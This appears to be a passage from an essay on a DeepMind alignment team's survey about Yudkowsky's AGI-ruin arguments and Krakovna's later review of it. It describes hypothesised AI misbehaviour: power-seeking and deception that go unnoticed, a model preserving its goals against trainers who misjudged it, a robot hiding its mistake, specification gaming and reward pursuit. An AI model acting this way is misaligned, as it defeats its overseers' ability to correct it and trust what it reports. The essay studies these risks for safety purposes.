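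All three probably reduce capability somewhat, and the size of that loss is one of the survey's cruxes. Every developer might accept a small loss, but if it is large, a careless competitor wins the race, which is what Yudkowsky expected.

In the slides, the team thought that a misaligned consequentialist would most likely arise when developers tune a model on human ratings to teach it what people want, because this tuning makes models more goal-directed and the tasks reward planning. It expected the cause to be a mixture of specification gaming, in which a system does what its trainers literally reward but not what they meant, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits the training cases but fails on new ones, as the warehouse robot did on the night shift. The team expected power-seeking and deception to follow, and thought people would probably fail to notice.

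The team proposed looking for a point during training where, for example, deception earned a reward, and steering the training elsewhere from there. This requires tools that show what is happening inside a network, as well as tests for dangerous abilities, because a system may behave well until it is too late. The team hoped its methods would only have to work while the system was still somewhere between safe and dangerous, and never against a misaligned superintelligence. Developers have advantages at that stage, because they choose the data and can start again. They can also train a model to beat their own methods and show decision-makers what happens.

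One reader asked what would stop a safe, highly competent and self-aware model from becoming dangerous later. The reply was that an aligned model would have an incentive to preserve its goals, though people would need to help it generalise them correctly. This is reassuring if one of those goals is to keep its operators in control, as in Byrnes's design. But the same incentive makes the coffee robot hide its mistake when its makers wanted tea. If the trainers wrongly judge a model aligned, its incentive to preserve its goals works against them. The plan therefore still needs corrigibility in the strict sense, and the reply included no explanation of how to get it.

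Even if the team learned how to avoid arbitrarily consequentialist systems, it would also have to persuade others not to build them. When another reader of the survey asked whether the team could block dangerous projects inside DeepMind, Krakovna replied that it could make recommendations and contribute to decisions, but could not shut projects down. She added that people who wanted to run such a project could in principle leave and start their own company.

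### Krakovna's later review

Krakovna reviewed the survey for LessWrong's retrospective on posts from 2022, whose results appeared in February 2024. She was glad to have run it, and guessed that the overall distribution of opinion "probably still holds" or had moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, though she said she didn't really know because she hadn't repeated the survey. By then the team was working on basically everything the survey had suggested.

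She thought the best language models were surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability, and still expected such models to be one of the safest paths to AGI in that respect. This supports the respondents who thought corrigibility's conflict with consequentialist reasoning could be avoided. But she was judging the models of 2023, and developers have since trained models much harder on completing long tasks, a kind of training the team's own slides had identified as a source of danger. She also thought models' ability to deceive lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, and warned that this could change.

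*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published that April, comes to a similar view of newer systems. Its writer observed that AI agents don't resist when users change their instructions, and follow the new ones. One commenter thought it was too early to tell, because these systems are not yet very coherent and should become more so as they get smarter. Other reviewers told the writer that the agents might simply be pursuing reward, which would produce the same behaviour for now.

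Krakovna had hoped that other groups would run the survey, but as far as she could see none had, though a few people had asked for the template. The results still come from eight people on one team, out of perhaps 20 to 25 full-time staff then working on alignment at DeepMind. These eight had also chosen to work on corrigible systems, and researchers who thought the approach hopeless would have been less likely to join them. That makes their confidence about item 24 weaker evidence, but their agreement with item 23 stronger evidence, because it went against their interest.
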